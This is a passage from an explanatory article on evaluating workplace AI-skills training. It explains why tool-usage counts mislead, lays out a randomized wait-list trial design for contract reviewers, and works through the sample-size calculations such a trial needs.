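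The program also awards a badge to people who complete a course covering six core skills. Technology companies developed many of the courses, and Skills England, a government agency, checked some of them against its benchmark. A course can cover the right skills without teaching people to use them well, so the badge mainly shows that its holder finished a suitable course. An employer might still value it as a sign of interest in AI.

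A certificate that requires an exam would show more, unless candidates can use a chatbot to answer the questions. The US Department of Labor's framework can help employers compare what courses teach, but they need other evidence to compare the courses' results.

### Why use is a poor measure of skill

Employers can use software to record how often each employee opens an AI tool. Judging a course by whether use goes up is reasonable if staff have barely tried a tool that suits their work. Beyond that point, use is a poor measure of skill. The developers in METR's study used AI on 84 percent of the recorded tasks that allowed it, and it slowed them down.

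Usage records can even make a weak user look better than a strong one. Someone who writes a clear brief may need two prompts, while someone who keeps telling the AI that its last fix didn't work may need twenty. Skilled users also avoid the tool when it is likely to be wrong, so on a chart of weekly use they look the same as colleagues who don't know how to start.

Setting a target for use makes the problem worse, because people can meet it with prompts they don't need. Suppose a firm tells everyone to send at least 20 prompts a week. Our office manager has ten jobs that suit the tool, so she also asks it to reword ten emails that were already fine. Her recorded use doubles, and she has less time to check contracts. If the firm introduced the target in the same month as a training course, the rise in use would make the course look successful. Agents make the number even easier to inflate,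 since one pointless instruction can set off dozens of recorded actions.

### A trial that an employer could run

Suppose a company has bought an AI tool for 400 employees who summarize and review contracts. It wants to know whether a two-day course is worth the money.

An employer or government should first write down which result will decide whether the training worked, such as the accuracy of a contract summary. If it waits until the end and checks ten unrelated measures, there is a 40 percent chance that at least one will show a statistically significant difference even if the training does nothing. Time is also worth measuring, including the time a supervisor spends correcting the work.

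Everyone then gets the tool on the same day and takes a short test with it. A computer randomly picks 200 people to take the course first. The others take it later, which is easier to justify to staff than never training them.

| Month | First 200 people | Other 200 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Get the tool, take a test | Get the tool, take a test |
| 1 | Take the course | Work as usual |
| 2 | Take a second test | Take a second test |
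| 7 | Take a third test | Take a third test |
| 8 | Work as usual | Take the course |

The second group has to wait for its training until after the third test, because otherwise nobody untrained remains for comparison. The seven-month wait may frustrate managers, but testing only in month 2 would miss the sort of fading that Xiao and colleagues saw within six weeks. If the AI model changes during the wait, both groups should get the new version at the same time so that neither gains an advantage.

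The test should use realistic contracts that don't appear in the course. Before using a task, the company should check that the tool's unedited reply doesn't already earn nearly full marks.

In some tasks, people should review a finished AI draft that contains a mistake, such as a summary that leaves out a condition on the notice period. Mistakes the current model has made are better than invented ones, which may be easier to spot. Other drafts should be correct, and a few should include surprising but true statements, as Peh and colleagues recommend, to show whether the course improved people's judgment or just made them more suspicious.

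Graders shouldn't know who took the course or which test a document came from. They should mark factual accuracy separately from style. Having two people grade some of the same documents will show how far the marks depend on the grader.

When the results come in, the company should compare all 200 people it assigned to the course, including any who skipped it, with all 200 it didn't assign. Those who skipped it are probably busier or less interested than the rest, and the company can't identify the matching people in the other group to leave them out too. For the same reason, the company should try hard to get everyone to take the later tests.

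This design shows whether offering the course works better than doing nothing, but not whether encouragement alone would work just as well. Adding a third group that gets only a friendly message suggesting three uses for the tool would help answer that.

Large employers can run experiments like this in the normal course of business. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* (Bloom and Moore, 2026) describes one at a large technology firm with thousands of sales and support workers. In 2024 and 2025, the firm gave AI tools to a randomly chosen group of these workers before giving them to everyone. It put all the employees who dealt with a given customer in the same group. The outcomes include sales success, customer satisfaction and what workers learned.

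The experiment tests access to a tool rather than training, and Bloom and Moore have not reported results yet. They registered it almost two years after it began, when the firm had already analyzed some of the outcomes, so the registration protects less against picking favorable results. But a firm that can randomize who gets a tool first can also randomize who takes a training course first.

### How many people the trial needs

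The number of people a trial needs depends on how small an effect the employer wants to detect. Let *d* be the true training effect in standard deviations and *n* the number of people in each group. If the employer repeated the trial many times, the measured difference between the groups would vary around *d* with a standard error (the typical size of the chance variation) of √(2/*n*).

A difference normally counts as significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that mark, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. So

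*d* = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

and solving for *n* gives

*n* = 15.7 / *d*²

Detecting an effect of 0.3 standard deviations therefore requires about 174 people per group, or 348 in total. The company with 400 employees has just enough. Because *d* is squared, detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people.

A course may well change only some people's behavior. In Chen and Bao's trial, for example, training raised the share of students who used AI by 15 percentage points. Suppose 15 percent of employees start working differently after a course and improve by 0.3 standard deviations, while the rest don't change. The average effect across all employees is then 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045 standard deviations.

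| Share of people who change | Average effect (SD) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.3 | 174 |
| 50% | 0.15 | about 700 |
| 15% | 0.045 | about 7,750 |

With 174 people per group and a true average effect of 0.045 standard deviations, the trial has only about a 7 percent chance of finding a significant difference. If the course were useless, the trial would still find a significant difference 5 percent of the time. A null result therefore barely helps to distinguish a useless course from one that helps a minority. If the trial finds a significant benefit, the estimate will be at least 0.21 standard deviations, nearly five times the true average.

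Many existing trials are much smaller. Puppart and Aru had 36 students. Even if they had split the students evenly, they could have reliably detected only an effect of about 0.93 standard deviations or more, which four minutes of reading is unlikely to produce.

Employers can test fewer people if they adjust for each person's score on the first test. If those scores have a correlation of 0.7 with scores on the second test, the adjustment cuts the number needed by about half, from 174 to 89 people per group. Giving each person several tasks also helps, because one unusually easy contract then has less effect on their score.

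The company could also limit the trial to people who seem most likely to change, such as those who have hardly used the tool. If half of them changed instead of 15 percent, it would need about 700 people per group instead of 7,750. It has to choose them before the random assignment, because comparing the people who changed after the course with everyone else would bring back the selection effect that the trial was meant to avoid.

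If 20 percent of people are likely to miss the final test, the company would need to start with about 218 per group to end up with 174. Trained employees may also pass on what they learn to untrained colleagues, which would make the course look less useful than it is. Assigning whole teams to the course reduces this problem, but people in the same team tend to get similar results, so each extra team member adds less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.1 between members' scores, the trial would need 1.9 times as many people to take the final test, or about 331 per group instead of 174.

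A firm with 30 employees is too small to run a useful trial of a modest training effect on its own. It could join other firms buying the same course. Each firm would randomly choose which employees take it first, and all the firms would use the same test. Industry associations or governments could organize this. The amended Article 4 requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the Commission could include a shared test in them.

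The UK program is large enough for the government to test the assumption behind it, though it would be difficult. Suppose workers' output has a standard deviation of 30 percent of the average (an invented figure). A gain of 1 percent is then 0.033 standard deviations, and a trial would need about 14,000 people per group to detect it. But the training is free and open to every adult, so the government can't easily keep anyone out. It could instead invite people at random and compare everyone it invited with everyone it didn't. If the invitations persuaded an extra 10 percent of those invited to complete a course, the average effect would be a tenth as large and the trial would need a hundred times as many people, about 1.4 million per group.
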